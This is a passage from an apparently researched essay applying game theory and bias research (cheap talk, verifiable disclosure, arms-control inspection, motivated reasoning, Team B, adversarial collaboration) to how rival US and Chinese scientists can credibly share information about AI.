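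With b = 1/20, each range is 0.2 longer than the last. Three ranges of length x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 add up to 1 if x is about 0.13, which puts the cut points near 0.13 and 0.47. Four ranges don't fit, since even with x = 0 they would add up to 1.2.

| Message | Truth lies between | Listener assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Middling" | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Strong" | 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

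A speaker at 0.40, who wants the listener to assume 0.45, will say "middling", because 0.30 is closer to 0.45 than 0.73 is. The next table shows how quickly talk loses its value as the bias grows. The last column shows how much the listener's average squared error falls compared with hearing nothing.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
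| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none |

At a bias of 1/4, even two ranges would have to differ in length by 1, the whole scale, so only one message is left and it conveys nothing. These figures are for the most informative outcome. The game always has another outcome, in which the speaker says anything at all and the listener ignores it, and the model doesn't guarantee that two delegations will avoid it.

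The ranges get wider in the direction of the bias. A speaker who wants to look strong can therefore be fairly precise about weakness but only vague about strength. If the speaker wants to look weak, the cut points move to 0.53 and 0.87, and the messages about strength become the precise ones. This supports the common-sense rule of giving more weight to statements against the speaker's interest, as long as the listener knows what that interest is.

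The speaker's bias also hurts the speaker. Because the listener allows for the bias, it doesn't raise y on average and only makes y less accurate. With b = 1/20, the speaker's average loss is about 0.018. The loss would be only 0.0025 if the speaker could promise to tell the exact truth and be believed. A country that exaggerates slightly may therefore have good reason to want a way to prove what it says.

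The bias b depends on the subject, though nobody can measure it in a real meeting. When scientists discuss how a model might escape from a test environment, each government wants the other to understand the danger, and the bias may be small. When they discuss how far one country's models are ahead, the bias could easily exceed 1/4, as Khrushchev's bias about missiles surely did. A scientist can't always separate the two subjects, because a frank account of an escape also reveals something about the model's strength. If the officials who decide on export controls will read the notes, the scientist may be as guarded about accidents as about strength.

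### When the listener does not know which way the speaker leans

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows the speaker's bias. A foreign delegation often doesn't, since the same Chinese scientist may want to look strong to investors and weak to Washington. This uncertainty can make talk more useful.

Suppose the bias is 1/4, which would make talk useless if the listener knew its direction, but the listener knows only that it is equally likely to be upward or downward. Two messages, "strong" and "weak", can then be informative. The listener estimates the truth at 0.69 after hearing "strong" and 0.31 after hearing "weak". A speaker who leans upward says "strong" whenever the truth is above 0.25, while one who leans downward says it only when the truth is above 0.75. Talk reduces the listener's average squared error by 42 percent. If everyone leaned upward, the listener would discount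 every claim of strength, and speakers would make the claim more and more often until it meant nothing. Here, some speakers who say "strong" lean downward, so the claim still carries some information.

Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find that in many cases both parties do better when the speaker's bias stays hidden than when a rule forces its disclosure. This counts against advising delegates to begin by declaring their interests, though that advice sounds sensible. But the benefit holds only on average. In the example, a country at 0.3 with an upward bias leads its rival to assume 0.69, more than double the truth. The listener also needs a fair idea of how likely each bias is, which two governments that rarely talk may not have.

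Sometimes listeners don't know whether a speaker is biased at all. Jiang describes work by Morgan and Stocken on stock analysts, some of whom share investors' interests while others want to push the share price up. Investors can believe bad news, since an analyst who wanted to push the price up would not report it, but they can't fully believe good news. Likewise, if a delegate may be either honest or boastful, listeners can believe what they say about their country's weaknesses. If the delegate may instead be either honest or hiding capabilities, listeners can believe claims of strength. When all three kinds of delegate are possible, listeners can't safely rely on either rule.

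A speaker may also have two audiences. In a model by Gigler that Jiang summarizes, a company wants investors to hear good news and competitors to hear bad news. Both hear the same public statement, so distorting it in either direction would hurt the company with one of them. This lets the company credibly disclose a rough range. A Chinese laboratory that sells shares and also wants American chips faces a similar conflict whenever it speaks in public. In a closed meeting with Americans, the investors aren't listening, so that restraint is gone. People may speak more candidly in private, as Samm Sacks observed of Track II meetings, but they can also shade the truth for one audience without hurting themselves with another.

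### Asking more than one expert

A listener who can't rely on one scientist might ask two. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a decision-maker who hears two biased experts in turn. Hearing both is always better if their biases run in opposite directions, but if both are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker learns no more than the less biased expert would have revealed alone.

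*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that when two or more experts answer several questions, the listener can generally learn the whole truth, however large the conflict of interest. This result does not carry over to experts who answer only one question, such as how strong a model is.

Suppose a foreign delegation wants to know how good a country's models are and how many advanced chips it has. A model developer wants the delegation to overrate the models but to be right about the chips, while a chip designer wants it to overrate the chips but to be right about the models. The delegation can ask the developer about the chips and the designer about the models, because neither has a reason to lie on that subject. If the developer instead wants the delegation to overrate both by the same amount, the developer can still say honestly which is further ahead,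 since equal exaggeration leaves the difference unchanged. The delegation then needs only one more honest answer from someone with a different bias.

In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested a simple version of the idea in the laboratory, with two questions and two possible answers to each. Listeners learned more from two speakers than from one, although how much depended on whether a speaker and the listener wanted the same thing on at least one question.

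These results require the experts to know the same facts, and scientists from rival states often don't. The developer has to know about the chips, and the designer about the models. Krishna and Morgan's experts can correct each other only because both know the truth. American scientists know about secret American programmes and Chinese scientists about secret Chinese ones, so a panel with one of each would have opposite interests but no shared knowledge of those programmes. If the Chinese scientist says that a military laboratory has 20,000 chips, the American can doubt the number but can't correct it.

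Two scientists from the same country may both know the facts, but they are also likely to have the same bias, at least when they talk to foreigners. They can agree beforehand on what to say. Secrecy rules may also keep each from knowing about the other's programme.

The condition is closer to being true for some questions than for others. Both sides can run a released model. Nvidia and its Chinese customers both know roughly what Nvidia has sold them, and people who have worked in both countries' laboratories know something about each. A panel with members from both countries is therefore most useful on these subjects, and least useful on the secret programmes that governments worry about most.

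### When costless talk changes behaviour

So far the speaker has been describing a fact, but diplomats more often talk about what their governments intend to do. Costless talk about intentions can matter a great deal. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two governments deciding at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly every government would like neither side to arm, but the worst outcome for each is to be unarmed while the other arms.

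A little fear can then spread widely. Suppose 2 percent of governments would arm whatever happened, and another 3 percent would arm if they saw a 2 percent chance of the other side arming. Now 5 percent will arm, which is enough to alarm a slightly calmer group, and so on. Under some conditions every government ends up arming, although 98 percent would have preferred that nobody did.

Now let each government call itself a dove or a hawk before it decides. Since everyone wants the other side to stay unarmed, one might expect them all to say "dove". Baliga and Sjöström explain with three types of government why they don't:

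- A normal government will arm only if it is almost sure that the other will. It says "dove", to make that less likely.
- A very tough government will arm regardless. It also says "dove", dishonestly, because it wants an unarmed opponent.
- A fairly tough government mainly wants to do whatever the other does. It says "hawk". This makes the other side more likely to arm, but it also removes any doubt about what the other side will do.

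Two governments that both say "dove" can be confident enough not to arm if very tough governments are rare, because the fairly tough ones have identified themselves. The chance of an arms race can then fall from certainty to almost zero, even though neither government has proved its claim.

The danger is that a very tough government will say "dove". In 1935 Britain and Germany agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one. The British found Hitler's real strength hard to assess but thought the agreement worth the risk, and Hitler signed treaties he did not intend to keep. Baliga and Sjöström think both sides may have meant what they said when they agreed to the nuclear test ban of 1963.

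Talk also fails if each side would rather arm even when it is sure that the other won't, as it might if striking first brought a large advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that two countries racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, should both prefer mutual restraint. They reason that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could provoke a war before it was finished, and would be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it. On that view, a country would race only if it expected the other to. But a government that felt sure of winning quickly and keeping control would race whatever conciliatory messages it received.

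Much therefore depends on how seriously leaders take the danger of losing control of AI. Scientists from the two countries can usefully discuss that danger, because it threatens both and doesn't depend much on which country is ahead.

Trager shows how even a private threat can be informative. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied through diplomatic channels, as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The reply was costless, and because no public heard it, Germany's leaders had not staked their reputations at home. Yet Russia believed it and from then on expected Germany to support Austria. One Russian diplomat said the warning was why Russia decided against declaring war on Austria.

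Trager argues that a threat is informative because it can damage the whole relationship. A state that hears one may build up its forces, look for new allies or strike first. A state that doesn't care much about the issue won't risk that, so a state that makes the threat probably does care. Trager also finds that determined states, much like Slantchev's strong states, sometimes try to catch the other side unprepared by withholding a warning that would have prevented a war.

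Claims about capability can sometimes work the same way. Suppose a country says privately that it has a very powerful unreleased model. If its rival believes this, the rival will stop pressing for concessions, which is worth 4 to the country, but will also cut off its foreign chips. A strong country that makes its own chips loses 1 from the cut-off, while a weak one that depends on imports loses 6. These figures match those in the bluffing game's demonstration and have the same effect. Either country could make the claim, but the rival's reaction means that only the strong one gains from it, so the rival can believe it.

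The example also shows how easily this can fail. A country with excellent models but few chips of its own, which may be China's position, would lose heavily from the cut-off, so it would keep quiet. If the rival's only reaction were to stop pressing, a weak country would make the claim too.

Concern for reputation can also discourage lying. Trager cites work by Anne Sartori, who argues that states avoid bluffing in private because they want other states to believe them in later disputes. A scientist who returns to the same dialogue every year has a similar reason to be careful, but only about claims that colleagues can eventually check. A false statement about a model due for release in three months is risky, while one about a military programme may go undetected for decades.

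### Evidence and the meaning of silence

A speaker can get round these difficulties by showing evidence that the listener can check, which economists call verifiable disclosure. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with the models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Surprisingly, speakers in those models end up revealing nearly everything voluntarily.

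Suppose a trusted tester privately scores each country's best model at 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, all equally likely, and gives the country a certificate of its score. Each country can show or withhold its certificate but can't forge one, and it wants to look as strong as possible. If every country kept quiet, a listener would assume the average score, 60. A country with 80 or 100 would do better to show its certificate, and once those countries did, the listener would assume a lower score for any country that stayed silent.

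| Scores of the silent countries | What a listener assumes | Who gains by showing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | nobody |

At the end, only the weakest country is silent, so listeners can infer that it is the weakest. Economists call this unravelling. Whether a low number is bad news depends on what the speaker wants. If the countries all wanted to look weak, in the hope of looser export controls, those with 20 and 40 would show their certificates first, and listeners would end up taking silence to mean 100.

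Many real claims fall between cheap talk and certified evidence, because speakers can lie but lying has drawbacks for them. In Kartik's model of this case, speakers exaggerate and listeners discount what they hear, but listeners can still learn much of the truth. Published benchmark scores seem to work a little like this. A reader who knows that companies' own scores run about 5 points high can subtract 5 and still learn something, though the right correction for a particular company may be larger or smaller.

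Unravelling usually stops early between states, because listeners know that a country may have innocent reasons for silence. Suppose a secrecy law forbids half of the countries in the example to show their certificates, whatever their scores, and outsiders don't know which half. A silent country may be hiding a low score or just obeying the law. Listeners should assume that it scored about 51, so countries with 20 or 40 do better by staying silent, while those with 60 or more still show their certificates if they can. If the law covers nine countries in ten, listeners should assume about 59, which makes silence nearly as good as showing an average score.

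This is close to the real situation, since the laws of both China and the United States forbid scientists to discuss much of what they know. A weak laboratory can use these laws to explain its silence, and so can a strong one that wants to look weak. For unravelling to work, governments would have to narrow the rules so that scientists who stayed silent about a particular subject did so by choice.

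Sometimes a delegate is silent because they don't know the answer. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers experts like this and concludes that a decision-maker who doesn't know the expert's bias treats silence fairly neutrally. One who knows that the expert wants to exaggerate will suspect that silence conceals a low figure, and will make a larger mistake if the expert had no information. Many delegates to US–China meetings have never seen an unreleased model, so a listener who treats every "I can't say" as an admission will often be wrong.

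A listener who doesn't know which way a speaker leans can still gain from costless talk, as the earlier example showed, but the same uncertainty hurts the listener when evidence is verifiable. Suppose half of the countries with certificates want to look strong and half want to look weak. The first group shows scores of 80 and 100 and hides 20 and 40, while the second does the reverse. The silent countries are then a mix of strong and weak that averages 60, so their silence doesn't count against them. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) proves a stronger result in a richer model, where some experts can get the listener to do exactly what they want without lying, and most others can do so in part.

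### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspection

Even a government willing to show its evidence may find doing so dangerous, because inspectors see more than the fact they came to check. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this explains why countries so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspections must be thorough enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting country would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

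A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can clash. Let t be the chance that inspectors catch a country that cheats. The country gains 10 by cheating if they miss it and loses 5 if they catch it, so on average cheating brings

10 × (1 − t) − 5 × t = 10 − 15t

Inspections therefore deter cheating only if t is at least two thirds. But more thorough inspections also reveal more about the inspected country's defences. Suppose exploiting that knowledge is worth 12t to the inspecting country, and keeping the agreement is worth 6. The inspecting country will break the agreement once t is above one half, so no level of inspection can both deter cheating and keep the inspecting country in the agreement. If the sites held fewer other secrets and the knowledge were worth only 8t, the limit would rise to three quarters, and any t between two thirds and three quarters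 would work.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing beyond whether a country was complying, countries could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the inspections as thorough as they needed. Distrust alone is therefore not enough to prevent an agreement. The obstacle is that inspections can also reveal information that endangers the inspected country.

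Their main example is Iraq. They argue that even after suspending its weapons programmes, it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow the government. Saddam Hussein may also have wanted doubt about his weapons to deter his enemies, but the two motives call for different remedies. A leader who fears exposure might accept inspections that reveal less about his guards and palaces, while one who wants his enemies to remain unsure would refuse those too.

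American intelligence read Iraq's behaviour much as unravelling would suggest. Coe and Vaynman write that its 2002 conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Analysts did not find the lack of direct evidence reassuring, because Iraq had previously hidden its programmes well. They were wrong about the weapons, although Iraq did plan to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

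A government may also refuse inspection because it is weaker than others think. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad limits on weapons would have required because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. Agreements on large warships were more successful because countries could count one another's battleships through espionage, without inspectors. Near the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for their treaty on intermediate-range missiles once they thought the danger of exposing other secrets was small.

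By these standards, AI looks difficult to monitor. Coe and Vaynman expect limits to be harder to monitor when a capability is small, quick to produce or similar to something civilian, and they note that a warship is easier to recognize than a cyberweapon. An AI model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related problem, which is that states want to limit the military uses of a technology without giving up its civilian ones.

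How much a country has to expose also depends on which claim it wants to prove. It can prove that it has a powerful model by letting a rival test the model on some problems, which reveals what the model can do but not necessarily how it works. To prove that it has no such model, it would have to open every place where one might be, including military sites. A country that truthfully says it is weak may therefore find its claim harder to prove than one that truthfully says it is strong, and a rival can learn little from its refusal to try.

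Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspections have historically worked under those conditions. This may be right for a single enormous project in its own buildings, but it is less convincing for companies today, which can use the same chips to serve customers one week and train a new model the next. An inspector could work out how much computing power a company had by counting its chips, but could not determine from the count what the company was using them for.

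## Motivated reasoning: misleading oneself first

The speakers in those models know the truth and decide how much of it to tell, but a real scientist may have come to believe the convenient answer long before the meeting starts. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the standard account of how this happens, distinguishes the wish to reach an accurate conclusion, whatever it may be, from the wish to reach a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion search their memories for facts and rules that support it. They accept the conclusion only if they find enough to persuade a neutral observer, so they feel objective. They don't notice that they searched selectively, or that with a different wish they might have justified the opposite conclusion.

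Selective checking can bias a number without anyone lying. Suppose a model's score on a test varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A team accepts any score above the model's true average. When a score is lower, the team looks for a fault in the set-up, finds one, fixes it, and runs the test again, keeping the second result. Its reported scores will be about 2 points too high on average. Each repair may be sensible, but the scores are biased because nobody looks for faults when the score is good. A team that hoped to look weak would recheck only the high scores, and its reported scores would be about 2 points too low on average.

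Kunda argues that people give up a conclusion they want to believe when they can't find a decent argument for it. This suggests that motivated reasoning will distort claims about unreleased models or a rival's intentions more than claims about a released model that anyone can test.

In a 1998 review of bias in the use of research, the psychologist Robert MacCoun distinguished motivated reasoning, which he called "hot" bias, from fraud, advocacy, "cold" bias and sceptical processing. Fraud and advocacy are both deliberate, but an advocate emphasizes helpful evidence without inventing any. "Cold" bias is ordinary error that people make even when they have no preference about the answer. Sceptical processing means judging new evidence partly by what one already knows, which is often reasonable.

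Suppose a Chinese and an American engineer both read that a Chinese laboratory has matched the best American model, and that such a report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs,

odds after reading = odds before reading × 3

The Chinese engineer has used the laboratory's earlier models and starts at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. The report triples those odds to 12 to 1, or about 92 percent. It also triples the American's odds, which moves the American from 20 percent to about 43 percent. They still disagree, but neither has reasoned badly. It would be motivated reasoning if the American dismissed the report because it was unwelcome but would have accepted an equally good report of an American success.

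A penalty for lying can deter only scientists who know that their statement is false. Those who believe a false but convenient claim will make it despite the penalty, and their sincerity may make them more persuasive than a liar.

### Taking sides before reading the file

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to show that a wish caused a belief, because people who want different things usually also know different things. Critics in the 1970s argued that prior beliefs could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. Experimenters can avoid much of this objection by assigning people to sides at random, so that a person's side doesn't depend on what they already knew.

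In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran an experiment based on a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Pairs of students played the two sides. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each knew the other had read them. Each then guessed how much a real judge had awarded, and earned a small bonus for coming close. They had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they didn't settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

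*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that in the early experiments, the guesses of students playing plaintiffs averaged almost twice those of students playing defendants. The students were probably not bluffing. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) explains that the researchers promised not to show the guesses to the other side, so nobody could gain by inflating them.

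In 1995 the group varied when people learned their role. Some pairs learned it before reading the file, while others read the file and made their guesses first, then learned their role just before negotiating. When people knew their role from the start, their guesses diverged more and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it late. Those who learned it late made unbiased guesses before they had a side, and they still bargained better after they were given one. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) gives the hypothesis behind the design, that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

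The finding that people settle less often when they know their role first is less secure than its fame suggests. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. They found a much smaller effect in the same direction, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect at all. They nevertheless call their replication successful, which seems generous. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated another well-known study of self-serving beliefs, from 2015, with a larger sample and some changes to the design, and found that beliefs leaned, if anything, the other way.

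There is firmer evidence that taking a side biases people's predictions. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) describes a classroom exercise in which 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court argument of a real insider-trading case. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. Students who had played judges were in between. Most of the students had been on their side for 40 minutes or less. The difference was smaller in a class that received its roles five days ahead, but that class also read a longer file.

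Spamann doubts that "motivated" is the right word, because the students made their predictions after they had finished arguing, when they had nothing left to gain. Building a case may have left them with more arguments for one side. The distinction may matter little for a scientist who has spent years explaining why their country's approach to AI is best.

### What reduces the bias

Before some students made their predictions, Spamann reminded them that they were now neutral observers and no longer advocates. The reminder had no detectable effect. Babcock and colleagues had earlier told people about the bias, but that didn't work either. People expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune themselves.

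Telling people more specifically to list the weaknesses in their own side's argument did work. In the 1997 experiment, 49 pairs of business students negotiated the motorcycle case, and 23 of the pairs had to make this list first.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

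The experiment was small, with only ten failures to settle, so the exact percentages mean little. But the result agrees with other research that Babcock and colleagues cite, in which people became less biased when they had to consider why they might be wrong. Asking people for weaknesses in their own case makes them look for arguments missing from their one-sided set, which asking them to be fair does not.

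In several experiments that Kunda reviewed, people reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their judgments to others, but only if they were told about this before they saw the evidence.

These experiments also complicate Fearon's account of disagreement between rival states, which relies on private information. The students had no private information and still disagreed. In Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, no settlement satisfies both once each puts its own chance of winning above 70 percent, and they could reach those beliefs after reading the same file. So sharing all the evidence may not be enough to get rival delegations to agree if each arrives with a case to make.

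Motivated reasoning also seems to affect which comparisons people choose. Teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania often argue about pay by pointing to comparable school districts. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of those negotiations, which found that each side tended to pick districts that favoured its case. Autor notes that some of these choices may have been tactical, since the negotiators knew what their answers implied. Scientists who choose which benchmarks to cite are in a similar position, and an outsider usually can't tell whether their choices are tactical or sincere.

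### Are skilled reasoners more biased?

If motivated reasoning means finding good arguments for what one wants to believe, clever people might be better at it. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested this in 2013 on 1,111 American adults. They measured each person's numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it, then showed some of them the results of an invented trial of a skin cream.

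| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

People did better without the cream, but one has to compare the proportions to see that. Most people glance at the 223 and conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers labeled as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Kahan and colleagues also swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that the correct answer about the ban was sometimes welcome to conservatives and sometimes to liberals.

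Numerate people did much better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, people of both parties were more likely to get the right answer when they liked that answer, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the more numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people put in the extra effort mainly when the obvious answer was unwelcome. The 20-point difference between the groups had a margin of error of 16 points, so it was not very secure even in the original data.

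Later tests have mostly failed to find the effect. Two researchers reported a failed replication in 2017. Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a post on the website of Kahan's research group, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. That was a fair question about one study, but other replications failed too. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which fixed its method and analysis in advance, did not find the effect. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists four studies that did not find it, and a fifth, from 2023, that took account of the objections to earlier replications, used a large probability sample of Americans, and still did not find it.

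The failed replications count against the claim that skill makes political bias worse, so it would be wrong to tell a delegation that its best mathematicians are its most biased members. But the replications don't show that skill protects people from bias, and they don't count against the broader claim that politics biases reasoning.

### Whether scientific training protects

MacCoun's review covers experiments on scientists themselves. In a 1977 experiment, Michael Mahoney asked 75 reviewers for a psychology journal to judge a manuscript that described the same method in every version but reported different results. Reviewers judged the paper more harshly when its results contradicted their own theoretical views, and their criticisms extended to the method.

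Jonathan Koehler found in 1993 that advanced science students, and researchers on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception, also rated studies that agreed with their views as better done. The effect was larger for broad judgments, such as overall quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. Koehler also showed that some of this effect might be reasonable, because a scientist with good grounds for thinking extrasensory perception impossible should suspect a hidden flaw in a study that finds it. This is MacCoun's sceptical processing, and it is hard to distinguish from motivated reasoning in people with a long-held opinion and a career built on it.

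Kahan's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* concludes from such research that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to motivated reasoning. Other professionals seem prone to it too. Stark and Milyavsky's *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* reviews earlier studies which found that lawyers and law students, on average, become overconfident when they represent a client. Other researchers gave staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry a version of Kahan's table, and the staff read it less accurately when it was about the minimum wage than when it was about skin cream.

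Judges are an encouraging exception. In 2016 Kahan and a different group of colleagues reported giving politically charged legal problems to 253 American judges. Liberal and conservative judges mostly agreed on the answers, although they disagreed about climate change much as the public does. So training may protect people, but only on the kind of question they trained for. Judges also have a professional duty not to take sides. A scientist who represents a country is trained in their own field but has no such duty, and will face many questions outside that field, such as what the other government intends.

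### Team B

Suspicion can distort judgment too, which is a problem when a suspicious group checks a biased one's work. Autor describes an experiment in which students played detectives questioning suspects about a mock theft. The researchers told some of them that 80 percent of suspects were guilty, and others that 20 percent were. Those who expected guilt were more likely to find it. The detectives reported pressing hardest on innocent suspects, presumably because those suspects kept denying the theft. A foreign scientist who truthfully says "we have no such model" to a delegation expecting concealment may get the same treatment.

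In 1976 the US government tried this kind of check on the CIA. Critics led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had accused the agency of underestimating Soviet missile forces for years. The CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let 16 outside experts examine the same secret data as his analysts and write competing assessments. The experts worked in three groups, and the name Team B now refers to the one on Soviet aims, chaired by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

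Team B concluded that the CIA had chronically underestimated the Soviet threat and that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 of their new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Like the American generals who had imagined missiles hidden in monasteries, Team B could treat missing evidence as support for what it already believed.

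Raymond Garthoff, a former official who later studied the declassified records, found that virtually all of the panel's criticisms were wrong and that its corrections always made the threat look bigger. Honest mistakes by a balanced group would have both overstated and understated the threat. Paul Warnke, a former arms control official, blamed the choice of members, all of whom had made careers of viewing the Soviet Union with alarm. The panel's conclusions reached the press soon after the 1976 election, and the CIA's own estimate that year moved closer to them.

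Defenders of the exercise have a reasonable case, because the CIA had made serious mistakes. After overestimating Soviet missiles in the 1950s, it predicted too few in the 1960s, and in 1976 it roughly doubled its own estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to the military. Pipes said that his panel had to answer one question, whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy, and that later evidence proved it did. The historian Derek Leebaert accepts that Team B made mistakes but argues that Russian sources have since supported it on all the key issues.

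The political scientist Richard Betts suggests that the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Soviet plans for fighting a nuclear war were clearly offensive, as Pipes said, and hardly anyone at the CIA disputed it. But a plan to strike hard if war comes is different from a wish for war, and there were many signs that Soviet leaders would do almost anything to avoid one. On this reading, Team B was largely right about Soviet doctrine but inferred too much from it about Soviet aims. Its weapons forecasts remain hard to defend. The competition would probably have worked better if the outsiders had disagreed with one another, and if both teams had first agreed on what evidence would show which was right.

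### Adversarial collaboration

That last step is part of adversarial collaboration, a procedure named by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Opponents in a scientific dispute design a test together, usually with a neutral arbiter, and write down beforehand what each theory predicts. They run the test and publish the result jointly. Each side can block a design that favours the other, and neither can easily dismiss a method it has approved.

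Adversarial collaboration has settled some disputes. In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez got opposite results on whether workers perform better when they help to set their own goals. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they compared their procedures and found that Latham's experimenters had explained the reasons for a goal they assigned, while Erez's had only announced it. Joint experiments confirmed that this difference accounted for most of the disagreement. In 2023 Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, resolved their dispute over whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. Their joint analysis of Killingsworth's data showed that happiness levels off for the unhappiest people but keeps rising for most others. In both cases each side had observed something real, so neither had to admit that it was simply wrong.

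Disputes between rival theories have gone less well. An earlier collaboration between Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, on errors in judging probability, ended with the two still disagreeing about what their joint experiments meant. A much larger collaboration tested two leading theories of consciousness on 256 people and published its main results in 2025. Important predictions of both theories failed, but neither theory's leading supporters abandoned it.

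In a related exercise in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spend eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. They could not run a decisive test because the question was about the distant future.

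Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often these collaborations change minds, and the ones that collapse may never be published. Kahneman, who took part in several, said late in his life that people hardly ever change their minds about anything that matters to them. But in the consciousness study, readers with no stake in either theory could still see which predictions had failed, because both sides had written them down in advance.

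## Soviet and American scientists on disputed facts: three cases

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists met several times to examine facts that their governments disputed, usually without a neutral arbiter. In Geneva in 1958 they agreed on how to detect nuclear tests, but the agreement began to break down within months. In the 1980s Soviet doctors gave American colleagues a false explanation of an anthrax epidemic, and a joint study refuted that explanation in 1994. Between 1986 and 1988, measurements on Soviet soil helped show that an American accusation about Soviet nuclear tests was probably wrong.

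### How to police a test ban

Since 1946 the two governments had argued over whether to ban nuclear weapons before or after agreeing on a way to detect cheating. In 1957 American diplomats proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev at first refused, calling such talks a delaying tactic and saying that technical experts could not solve political problems, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, a history that draws on the verbatim records. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its own tests, which according to the National Security Archive put Washington under great political pressure. Khrushchev accepted the technical talks two months later.

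The Americans disagreed among themselves. President Eisenhower leaned towards a ban, but the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed one. Their delegation included Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a ban, and Robert Bacher, a moderate supporter, under a neutral chairman, James Fisk. The secretary of state said the scientists would need no political guidance.

The Conference of Experts met in July and August 1958. Four Western countries sent a single team, while the Soviet Union and three of its allies each sent their own, though Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* calls it in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts compared ways of detecting explosions by sound, radioactive debris, radio signals and seismic waves. They recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 stations on land and about 10 on ships. The stations would be 1,000 to more than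 3,500 kilometres apart, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*.

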